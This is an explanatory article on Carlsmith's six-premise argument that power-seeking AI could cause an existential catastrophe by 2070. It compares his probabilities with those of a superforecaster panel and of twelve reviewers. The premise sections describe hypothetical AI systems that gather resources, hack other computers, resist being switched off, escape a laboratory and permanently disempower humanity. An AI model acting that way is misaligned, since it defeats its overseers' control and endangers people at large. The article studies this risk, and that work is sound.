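# Superforecasters on the Six Premises of the Power-Seeking AI Argument

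## The six premises and how they combine

Some AI researchers and philosophers worry that people will build AI agents more capable than themselves and permanently lose control of them. They argue that money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable agent with the wrong goal has a reason to gather them and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. This would make the problem different from an ordinary accident such as a reactor meltdown, because the agent would be working against the people trying to fix it.

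Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this worry into an argument with six premises. Carlsmith, who wrote it at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to a panel of superforecasters, whose overall figure was 1% (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*).

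People earn the title "superforecaster" through their forecasting scores. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly geopolitical. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013 (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The organisers used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The Good Judgment Project won. Its leaders, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, had recruited thousands of volunteers online, and each year they named the top 2% superforecasters. About 70% of these kept the status the next year, which is hard to explain by luck. The company Good Judgment grew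 out of that project. Most of the tournament's questions closed in under a year, whereas Carlsmith's premises run to 2070.

### What kind of system

The argument concerns only what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has to have all three properties.

*Advanced capability* means that a system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. An AI that did science better than the best scientists would qualify even if it were bad at running a company. Carlsmith deliberately sets this bar below "human-level AI", and he admits that it includes some systems that might not be very threatening. This affects forecasts, because a lower bar makes such systems more likely to arrive but less likely to take over the world.

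*Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Carlsmith's human example is planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. He also counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to choose its moves. Thermostats don't count. Neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it produces the plan to achieve an objective of its own.

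A system has *strategic awareness* if the world model it uses for planning covers the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical environment. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its planning. AlphaGo plans well and plays Go at a superhuman level, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that the AI systems of the day lacked planning, strategic awareness or both.

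An APS system can be made up of several programs. Carlsmith imagines a firm that automates its chief executive's job with several narrow systems. One predicts earnings, another proposes plans that the first will score highly, another predicts whether a panel of judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another splits the chosen plan into tasks. None of these components aims to make the company money, but the combined system does, and it can be an APS system.

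### Practical PS-alignment

Carlsmith calls behaviour *misaligned* when designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is bad at its job but not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a poor presentation.

Most misalignment would not threaten humanity. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it send power only to town A during certain storms. Town B suffers, but the harm goes no further. This becomes misaligned *power-seeking* if the system hacks into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resists when engineers try to remove it from the grid.

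Carlsmith then distinguishes two standards, using "PS" for power-seeking. A system is *fully PS-aligned* if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any input that the laws of physics allow, and *practically PS-aligned* if it does not do so on any input it will in fact receive. The premises use the practical standard, which depends on the system's circumstances as well as on the system itself. The same system might meet it in a closed laboratory and fail it on the open internet. Developers can therefore work towards it by improving a system's objectives, limiting what it can do, or controlling the inputs it receives.

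The hypothesis of *instrumental convergence* links faulty objectives to power-seeking. In Carlsmith's version, if an APS system plans strategically towards problematic objectives, people should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. He treats this as an empirical claim and can imagine exceptions, such as a grid system that favours town A but never considers plans that involve grabbing power. He also lists the hypothesis among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

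### The premises

Carlsmith asks whether all of the following will hold by 2070. The short names are his own, from the 2023 post.

1. **Timelines.** It becomes possible, and financially feasible, to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives.** There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment Difficulty.** It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed than to build ones that would not be, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway.
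4. **High-Impact Failures.** Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, collectively causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** This disempowerment constitutes an existential catastrophe.

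Several of the premises are easy to misread. The timelines premise is about what people could build and afford, whether or not anyone builds it. The incentives premise covers more than demand for agents themselves. Carlsmith imagines a world where people want tables and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood. He would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would happily take a fire-resistant one. Likewise, the premise is true if the most efficient way to build a useful AI happens to produce a strategic planner.

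The Alignment Difficulty premise compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build unsafe systems that look good enough to release. It could be false even if safe systems were very hard to build, as long as the unsafe ones were about as hard. It can also be true even if the people deciding whether to release a system don't know it. "Deployment" here means the point where a system moves from development and testing into a position of real influence, even if humans carry out its instructions.

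The trillion-dollar threshold in High-Impact Failures is a total across incidents and systems. For comparison, Carlsmith cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, about $770 billion for Chernobyl, and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone, the last estimated by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. All but the Covid-19 figure are in 2021 dollars. The threshold is therefore roughly six times the cost of Katrina and far below the estimate for Covid-19. Disempowerment does not require a single AI system to rule the world. Many misaligned systems competing with one another would also qualify if humans had no say left. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are out of power even though no single human rules the world.

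Adapting a definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction is the clearest case. Permanent loss of control with people still alive could also qualify, and the Catastrophe premise concerns whether it does. The argument excludes disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong humans, and those in which misaligned systems do terrible harm without seeking power.

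Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives a version that is easier to remember: some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk; some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals; some of those systems will seek power to achieve their goals; and this will lead to human disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe. However, her summary doesn't include a date or a damage threshold, and forecasters need both.

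### Each premise assumes the ones before it

Every premise after Timelines carries the condition that all the earlier ones are true. Writing the bar as "given", the probability of the whole chain is

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5).

This is an ordinary rule of probability, and it holds however strongly the premises depend on one another. Someone who thinks APS systems are very unlikely by 2070 must still estimate Disempowerment on the assumption that they have arrived, that companies and governments have strong reasons to use them, that safe ones have proved much harder to build, and that misaligned ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Many safeguards would already have failed in that world, which is evidence about the ones that remain.

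Doubt about Timelines should affect only the Timelines estimate. A sceptic who gives Timelines 10% and agrees with Carlsmith on every later premise gets a total of about 0.8%. If her doubt about Timelines also leads her to give Disempowerment 20% instead of 40%, the total drops to 0.4%, and she has counted the same doubt twice. Carlsmith worried about errors of this sort, which critics discuss as the multiple-stage fallacy.

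Here are his own figures from 2021, with the product after each step.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each running product is itself a forecast. On these numbers, there is a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 along this route, and a 5.4% chance that it does that damage and then disempowers humanity. Multiplying the five premises other than Timelines gives 7.9%, Carlsmith's implied risk if APS systems become feasible by 2070.

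Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, at 40% each, lower the combined probability the most. On Alignment Difficulty, Carlsmith expected *full* PS-alignment to be very hard, but he was much less sure how hard the practical standard would be, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. On Disempowerment, he saw a very big gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control, but he thought a world that had already suffered that much damage would be in dire shape. He gave Catastrophe 95% and said he had not thought about it very much.

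### Carlsmith's checks on the 5%

Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on these numbers, and he has since raised his overall estimate. He did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for worrying about it. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turned out wrong.

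The product of the six probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. A misaligned system might escape from a laboratory before anyone chose to deploy it, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

Carlsmith also varied the inputs. The product fell to about 1% with low-end estimates for the premises and rose to about 40% with high-end estimates. Multiplication makes the spread this wide. Six answers of 46% multiply to about 1% and six answers of 86% to about 40%, and many reasonable people could disagree by that much on questions this vague. His central estimate itself moved between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

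His other check, in an appendix, was to restate the argument with only three premises. People may be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, which would push the total lower as premises are added. He kept Timelines at 65%, dropped Incentives, and gave Alignment Difficulty 35%, a little lower than before, because without strong incentives it is harder for an unsafe system to look worth deploying. He combined the remaining premises into one, that deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe, and gave it 20%. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%.

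The agreement is only partly reassuring. The three-premise version requires less than the six-premise one, so its total should be at least as high, but it is slightly lower, at 4.6% against 5.1%. This discrepancy hardly matters given a range of 1% to 40%. The larger weakness is that Carlsmith produced both sets of numbers himself while trying to make them consistent. He conceded that the exercise did little to prevent bias, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

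## How the superforecaster panel worked and what it answered

The superforecaster panel compared Carlsmith's numbers with the judgment of people who had not helped produce them. The project was started in 2022 by the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and treated AI as one of its main priorities. That September, the Fund opened a competition with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed or changed its views on the future of AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, said the Fund's interest in AI depended on several very difficult judgments that other people had not examined closely enough. Different answers would change how the Fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

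Carlsmith's report influenced those judgments. Beckstead thought its probabilities were "pretty reasonable", though the total was perhaps somewhat low, and he expected to change his view if someone convinced him that the premises deserved much higher or lower ones. The Fund also planned to have a group of superforecasters, picked by Good Judgment, re-judge some competition entries in case the Fund had been unfair to its critics. Beckstead described this group as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people" and admitted that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term events.

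FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy then took over funding the superforecaster review, as Carlsmith explains in a footnote to his 2023 post. Open Philanthropy's public notice lists a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. Under the contract, the forecasters would give their own probabilities for the questions in Carlsmith's report. They would also predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to end humanity or permanently limit its potential. Thirty-three people took part, so the contract comes to at most $7,000 each.

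Open Philanthropy was therefore paying outsiders to assess the work of its own employee. Any pressure this put on the forecasters to agree with him had little effect, since their overall estimate was a fifth of his. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* valued the exercise as an outside check on the big effective altruist organisations, which put a lot of money into AI risk, but thought it plausible that some of the superforecasters belonged to the movement themselves.

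### Answering alone, then as a team

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered on their own. Ten described themselves as AI experts, and the other eleven were generalists, listed in the public results spreadsheet as "AI Non-experts". Both groups were proven forecasters who differed in their knowledge of AI, and the AI experts were not a sample of AI researchers.

The superforecasters completed almost the same survey that Carlsmith's earlier reviewers had, giving a probability for each premise, an overall probability and a written review. Good Judgment's version had one extra question. After a short warning about the multiple-stage fallacy, it asked whether the product of their six answers differed much from the probability they would have given the whole outcome directly, and in which direction.

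After that, Good Judgment posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, question one another and revise their answers. Twelve more superforecasters joined at this stage. In spring 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last update and took the median (the middle value) of everyone's most recent forecasts. The median would therefore include older forecasts from anyone who made no changes that spring.

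The individual answers from September record what each forecaster thought before the team discussion. Once people have seen each other's numbers, they tend to drift towards the group, and nobody can tell how much they agreed to begin with. But discussion can help a forecaster learn a fact or spot a misreading that she would have missed alone.

### The two sets of medians

| Premise | Isolated round, September 2022 | Final aggregation, spring 2023 | Change in points |
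|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | +12.5 |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | +5 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 50% | 58% | +8 |
| High-Impact Failures | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | −8.5 |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | −36.5 |
| Overall | 0.3% | 1% | +0.7 |

By spring, the panel had raised its probabilities for the first three premises and lowered them for the last three. It thought it more likely that APS systems would arrive and that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. It thought it less likely that the resulting failures would do a trillion dollars of damage, and much less likely that they would grow into a permanent loss of human control. The probability for Catastrophe fell the most in percentage points, while the probability for Disempowerment fell the most in proportion, by almost two-thirds.

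The panel's overall median rose from 0.3% to 1%, although its medians for the last three premises fell. The product of the six medians also fell, from about 0.9% for the isolated forecasts to about 0.2% for the final ones. The overall median could rise while the product fell because it is the median of the forecasters' own totals, which need not match that product.

The "change" column can't safely be read as the effect of discussion, because the twelve newcomers could also have moved the medians. For example, twenty of the original 21 forecasters gave a usable number for Catastrophe in September. Seven of them chose 20% or less, and thirteen chose 50% or more. If none of the twenty had changed their answers, and nine newcomers had chosen 30% and three had chosen 90%, the median would still have dropped from 76.5% to 40%, the figure in the final aggregation.

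There is no evidence that this happened, and some of the original forecasters probably did move. But the public spreadsheet has only medians for the final round, so nobody can use it to distinguish the people who changed their answers from those who joined later. A third explanation is the time between the two rounds. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those roughly eight months, and a forecaster might have raised Timelines in the spring because of the news rather than anything a teammate wrote.

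Each median was also calculated separately for its own column, so the row of medians does not describe any particular person's view. For example, the forecaster with the middle estimate on Timelines did not have the middle estimate on Disempowerment.

### How far apart the forecasters were

The forecasters disagreed very widely, which the medians don't show. In the isolated round, answers ranged from 5% to 91.5% on Timelines, from 5% to 100% on Alignment Difficulty, and from 0.001% to 100% on High-Impact Failures. Here are six of the 21 rows.

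| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Expert #3 | 90% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 98% | 7.7% |
| AI Expert #8 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 0.001% | 1% | 50% | 0.000002% |
| AI Expert #9 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Non-expert #2 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 95% | 0.1% |
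| Non-expert #3 | 60% | 70% | 5% | 60% | 1% | 95% | "Less than 1%" |
| Non-expert #6 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 99% | 12% |

AI Expert #8 and Non-expert #6 agreed almost completely that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems and that safe ones would be much harder to build. But one thought it practically impossible that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, while the other was certain they would. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of six million.

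Two forecasters could also reach low totals for different reasons. Non-expert #2 gave Disempowerment 40% and Catastrophe 95%, the same as Carlsmith, but gave Timelines only 5%. With Carlsmith's 65% for Timelines, that forecaster's total would be about 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Non-expert #3 was close to Carlsmith on Timelines and High-Impact Failures, but gave Alignment Difficulty 5% and Disempowerment 1%, which made the total low. An argument that changed Non-expert #2's mind might therefore not change Non-expert #3's.

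The overall answers fall into two clusters. Of the 21 forecasters, 18 gave a single number, with 13 at 0.8% or below and five at 5% or above. The final figure of 1% is therefore in a range that none of the 18 chose when working alone. The median doesn't depend on how far the high answers are from the middle. The mean of the 18 answers is about 2.6%, some ten times the median, and nearly all of it comes from the five high answers.

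Both the mean and the median have drawbacks. A few forecasters can dominate the mean, and an outlier might just be a mistake. The median would be the same if those five people had written 50% instead of 5% to 15%, although a reader who worries about catastrophes would want to know the difference. A quarter of the panel put the risk at or above Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, which the median of 0.3% does not show.

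### AI experts and generalists

The two groups' medians are calculated from the spreadsheet's rows for the isolated round, excluding non-numeric answers, and are not Good Judgment's own figures.

| Premise | 10 AI experts | 11 generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 15% |
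| Catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% |
| Overall | 0.15% | 0.35% |

Compared with the superforecasters, the experts thought it more likely that APS systems would arrive and that safe ones would be much harder to build. They thought it considerably less likely that this would lead to a trillion dollars of damage. The two groups gave almost the same estimate for Disempowerment.

The experts and generalists disagreed about the catastrophe premise. Six of the ten experts put its probability at 20% or less, while seven of the ten generalists who gave a usable answer put it at 95% or more. The final median, 40%, falls between these two clusters. The spreadsheet has no individual answers from the spring, so it can't show whether one group moved toward the other's view or newcomers shifted the median.

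The groups are small, so some of the medians are sensitive to individual answers. The experts' 13.5% on High-Impact Failures is the midpoint between one person's 7% and another's 20%, so a single changed answer could shift it by several points. The gap on Catastrophe is much too large for such a shift to matter.

The panel's AI experts were not more worried overall than its other forecasters. Both groups had a median overall estimate below half a percent, and the experts' median was lower. But the experts' estimates were more spread out, and included the panel's highest, 15%, and its three lowest, one of which the spreadsheet shows as 0.0%. Almost every expert gave a different answer, so they shouldn't be quoted as a bloc.

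### When AGI would arrive, and how dangerous it would be

In the second part of the project, the superforecasters answered more general questions. Good Judgment's wording closely follows the propositions in the Future Fund's competition, so Beckstead's answers are a useful comparison. He gave them as betting odds he would consider fair, and stressed that they were his own and did not necessarily represent the views of his team or its funders.

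| Question | Panel, spring 2023 | Beckstead, September 2022 | Probabilities at which the Fund would pay $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 12% | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI by 2070 | 40% | no figure | none |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Extinction or a drastic loss of potential through losing control of AGI, if AGI exists by 2070 | 6%, by 2200 | 15%, no end date | 7% or 35% |

The panel and Beckstead agreed on the probability of AGI by 2100, but Beckstead put more of it in the early decades. He expected computer hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some time and was less sure that this progress would last. A straight line between his figures for 2043 and 2100 gives about 39% for 2070, almost the same as the panel's 40%. The panel's probability rises fastest between 2043 and 2070, by 28 points or about one point a year, compared with roughly 0.6 points a year before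 2043 and 0.7 after 2070.

Beckstead's estimate of the danger was two and a half times the panel's 6%. The Fund had promised $500,000 to anyone who published an analysis that lowered its own estimate to 7%. The panel's figure was below that threshold, so the disagreement was large by the Fund's own standard. The superforecasters could not have won a prize, because the competition rewarded arguments that persuaded the Fund and had ended before the panel's final median existed.

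The 6% is consistent with the panel's 1% because it is conditional on AGI arriving, covers another 130 years, and concerns a different kind of system.

Beckstead defines AGI as AI that transforms the world about as much as software able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less would. The threshold for an APS system is lower, since it has to excel at only some tasks. This helps explain how the panel's median probabilities for 2070 could be 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI. If every AGI also counts as an APS system, these medians imply that, if APS systems exist by 2070, there is a 50% chance that AGI does not. Carlsmith accepts that the two figures are compatible but leaves open whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

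Later forecasts by other superforecasters put AGI earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organisation, runs a repeated survey of experts and superforecasters called LEAP. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, provided that it arrives before 2100. Good Judgment's panel gave no median year, but its three probabilities imply a median of about 2060 under the same condition, if the probability rises evenly between 2043 and 2070. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The difference of about thirteen years could reflect three more years of evidence, different people or different definitions, and the two medians alone cannot show which.

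Neither that survey nor the institute's next one is another round of Good Judgment's panel. The May and June survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covered topics such as financial losses from cybercrime, a slide into authoritarianism in one of the ten largest economies, and a major government restricting the release of an AI model. These questions don't follow Carlsmith's chain of premises. The panel's latest figures on all six premises are from spring 2023.

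### Problems in the record

After discussing the matter with Good Judgment, Carlsmith made two changes to the individual data. The first concerns AI Expert #10, who had given every forecast twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. This distorted the medians, so Carlsmith averaged the two. The change was reasonable, but the resulting row is not a set of forecasts the expert actually gave. Its premises multiply to about 0.005%, while its overall figure is 0.1%, because multiplying averaged premises does not give the same result as averaging the two totals.

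The second change concerns Non-expert #8, who answered 0.01% to several questions in the original data. Carlsmith felt that the written review supported something different, so he replaced the numbers with "No answer" for Alignment Difficulty, "Less than .5%" for Disempowerment, "<.5% or 5%" for Catastrophe and "Well below .5%" overall. These entries are closer to what the person wrote, but the spreadsheet's median skips them because they are text, so all four medians leave out a very sceptical forecaster. Counting the vague answers as low numbers would lower the panel's Disempowerment median from 13.5% to 12% and its Catastrophe median from 76.5% to 75%. The Disempowerment median for the generalists alone would fall further, from 15% to 10%.

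Two other forecasters gave overall answers that can't be included in the median. Non-expert #3 wrote "Less than 1%" and Non-expert #10 wrote "20% or around 0%". The isolated overall median therefore covers eighteen people. Calculated from the displayed figures, it is 0.25%, which the spreadsheet rounds up to 0.3%. Replacing the three verbal answers with any numbers that fit their wording keeps the median between 0.2% and 0.4%.

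A deeper problem is that the overall column mixes two kinds of answer. For thirteen of the 21 forecasters, the overall figure is the product of the six premises, to within rounding. For a few others, it clearly isn't. AI Expert #9 put the total at 15%, although their premises multiply to 0.4%. They gave Catastrophe, the last premise, only a 10% chance if the other five held, so the probability of all six can't exceed 10%. Either the 15% covers more than the six premises or the forecaster was inconsistent. AI Expert #4 put the total at 5%, with premises that multiply to less than 0.01%. The isolated median of 0.3% is therefore neither purely a direct estimate nor purely a product of the premises.

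The public set of written reviews is also incomplete. The spreadsheet links to seventeen, and the other four forecasters, all AI experts, declined to make theirs public. Readers can therefore see the reasons of every generalist but of only six of the ten experts. The missing reviews include those of AI Expert #3, who gave Disempowerment 70%, the highest figure on the panel, and AI Expert #8, who gave High-Impact Failures 0.001%. Sources differ on two details that don't affect the forecasts. Good Judgment's page lists three withheld reviews, while the spreadsheet lists four, and the final round is dated to either April or May 2023, with Carlsmith and the spreadsheet both giving May.

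Some online sources misreport the panel's answers. A web page called *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument* has a table with the superforecasters at 55%, 78%, 25%, 35%, 25% and 85%, and about 0.4% overall. These figures match neither the isolated round nor the final aggregation, and they multiply to 0.8%, twice the stated total. The page also presents Alignment Difficulty as the largest source of disagreement, with the superforecasters more optimistic than Carlsmith. The panel was more pessimistic than him on that premise, with a final median of 58% against his 40%. An automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum also had the panel rating Alignment Difficulty lower than Carlsmith, and a reader corrected it in the comments.

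## What the author and his reviewers estimated

The superforecasters were the second group to estimate probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. In 2021 Open Philanthropy had begun asking people to read a draft of his report and give their own probabilities, and twelve of them let Carlsmith publish theirs. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to above 77%.

### Who the reviewers were and what they were asked

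Open Philanthropy approached people from several fields. David Thorstad, David Wallace, Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein are philosophers. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk. Neel Nanda worked on AI safety and Ben Garfinkel on AI governance. Eli Lifland was a forecaster, and Daniel Kokotajlo had written the 2019 article on the Good Judgment Project's methods. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to have it published in the same form, so it is not in the public set.

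Good Judgment chose its panel for their forecasting records, but nobody needed one to be on this list. Several reviewers had spent years thinking about the argument. That could have made their estimates better informed, or it could mean they took up the subject because they were already worried about it. Not everyone on the list can have been worried, because four of the twelve put the total below 1%.

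Aschenbrenner's completed form shows how the survey worked. Reviewers read the report, answered the questions (short answers were fine) and emailed the form to Open Philanthropy, which shared it with Carlsmith unless they asked for something to stay private. For each premise, the form contained a summary of Carlsmith's reasons, a question about whether they were persuasive, and then a question about the premise's probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. A footnote explained what a probability meant with the example that someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather bet $10,000 on a ten-sided die coming up 1 than on the event.

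The superforecasters later used almost the same form. The reviewers did not work in teams, although Carlsmith wrote replies in some of their documents, so the fairest comparison is with the round in which the superforecasters worked alone.

Both groups knew Carlsmith's numbers before choosing their own, which may have moved their estimates closer to his. On Incentives, Aschenbrenner wrote, "Joe gives 80%; that seems right to me." Nine of the 65 premise figures that the reviewers gave in the standard format are identical to Carlsmith's. But this influence would have affected both groups, so it can't explain why only the superforecasters ended up far below him on the later premises.

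### The twelve sets of figures

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | no answer | 95%, given Timelines only | 95% for the last three premises together | see left | see left | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
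| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | 50% | no answer | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
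| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

Soares estimated the three-premise version in the appendix to Carlsmith's report, so his answers don't fit the columns. He gave those premises about 85%, 95% and 95%, against Carlsmith's 65%, 35% and 20%. His 95% for Alignment Difficulty is conditional only on APS systems being feasible, while everyone else's figure in that column is also conditional on strong incentives to build them. His other 95% covers High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe together. It can't be divided among the three, but each must be at least 95%. On the three-premise version, if APS systems become feasible, Carlsmith's numbers imply a 7% chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply 90%.

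The row for Anonymous 2 is the hardest to trust. The Timelines answer could mean "above 99%" or "above 0.99%", and the reviewer may have misunderstood the Catastrophe premise. Someone who thought AI would almost certainly not disempower humanity could easily write a tiny number there, forgetting that the question assumes it already has.

The overall estimate did not have to equal the product of the six premise estimates. Nine reviewers estimated all six premises, and for eight of them the overall estimate is within a percentage point of the product. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to 44%, but he put the overall figure at 65%, in keeping with his distrust of long chains of premises.

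### The three highest estimates

For most reviewers, Carlsmith boiled the main objections down to a few lines, and the descriptions here largely follow those lines.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called that number "much too low". He differs from Carlsmith mostly because he expects governments and companies to respond incompetently, and only a little because he has shorter timelines. He thinks people would fail at alignment even if it were only moderately hard. He also doubts that warning shots would save people, because he thinks few systems would be capable enough to do serious damage but still weak enough for people to stop.

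Kokotajlo shared the pessimism about how the world would respond. He thought much of other people's optimism depended on getting suitable warning shots, and he saw many ways they might not happen. His 95% for permanent disempowerment, given that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, is the highest figure in that column. His median date for APS systems was 2030, yet he gave only a 77% chance that they would be feasible by 2070. That leaves 27 percentage points for the four decades after 2030 and 23 for later or never.

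Lifland's estimate was 30%. He gave Timelines and Catastrophe the same probabilities as Carlsmith, and raised the four premises in between from 80% to 90%, 40% to 75%, 65% to 90%, and 40% to 80%. None of these changes is more than 40 points, but together they multiply the total by almost six. His main reason is that many separate developers might each release a dangerous system, so it isn't enough for most of them to be careful. He thinks people forget this when they ask how one disaster would unfold. He also thinks the six premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as developers deploying systems that don't even look attractive to deploy. He put the probability of existential catastrophe through AI by any route at 35–40%.

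### The middle of the range

Levinstein, who estimated 12%, wanted Carlsmith to consider the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems. He also thought people might hand power to AI systems voluntarily, which would make a takeover easier. On the other hand, he suggested that humans might have advantages that don't depend on intelligence, and noted that humans, the one familiar example of highly intelligent agents, aren't especially power-seeking. He gave Incentives a lower probability than Carlsmith did, and gave each of the next three premises a higher one.

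Nanda, at 9%, has a similar pattern. He gave Incentives only 50%, but Alignment Difficulty 70% and Disempowerment 64%. He thought Carlsmith treated the decision to release a system too much as a rational weighing of pros and cons, and paid too little attention to people's usual biases. This would help explain why his estimates rise once the incentives are assumed. He also wanted a separate premise for warning shots.

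Tarsney's 3.5% is the closest to Carlsmith's total. He differs most on High-Impact Failures, at 40% against Carlsmith's 65%, because he was somewhat more optimistic about avoiding failures on that scale. He also made the unusual point that in worlds where AI systems take power, humans might have been wrong to refuse it to them. This fits his 80% on Catastrophe, because a transfer of power that ought to have happened anyway is less obviously a disaster.

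### Six low estimates with different causes

Replacing a reviewer's figure with Carlsmith's shows how much that premise contributes to a low total. Wallace's total is low mainly because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. With Carlsmith's 65%, his total would be about 11%, more than twice Carlsmith's own. He gave High-Impact Failures 95%, the highest figure in that column, and Disempowerment 75%. His low total is therefore little reassurance to anyone who expects such systems soon. His 30% for Alignment Difficulty also lowers the total a little, and it fits his suspicion that people will need to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system at all.

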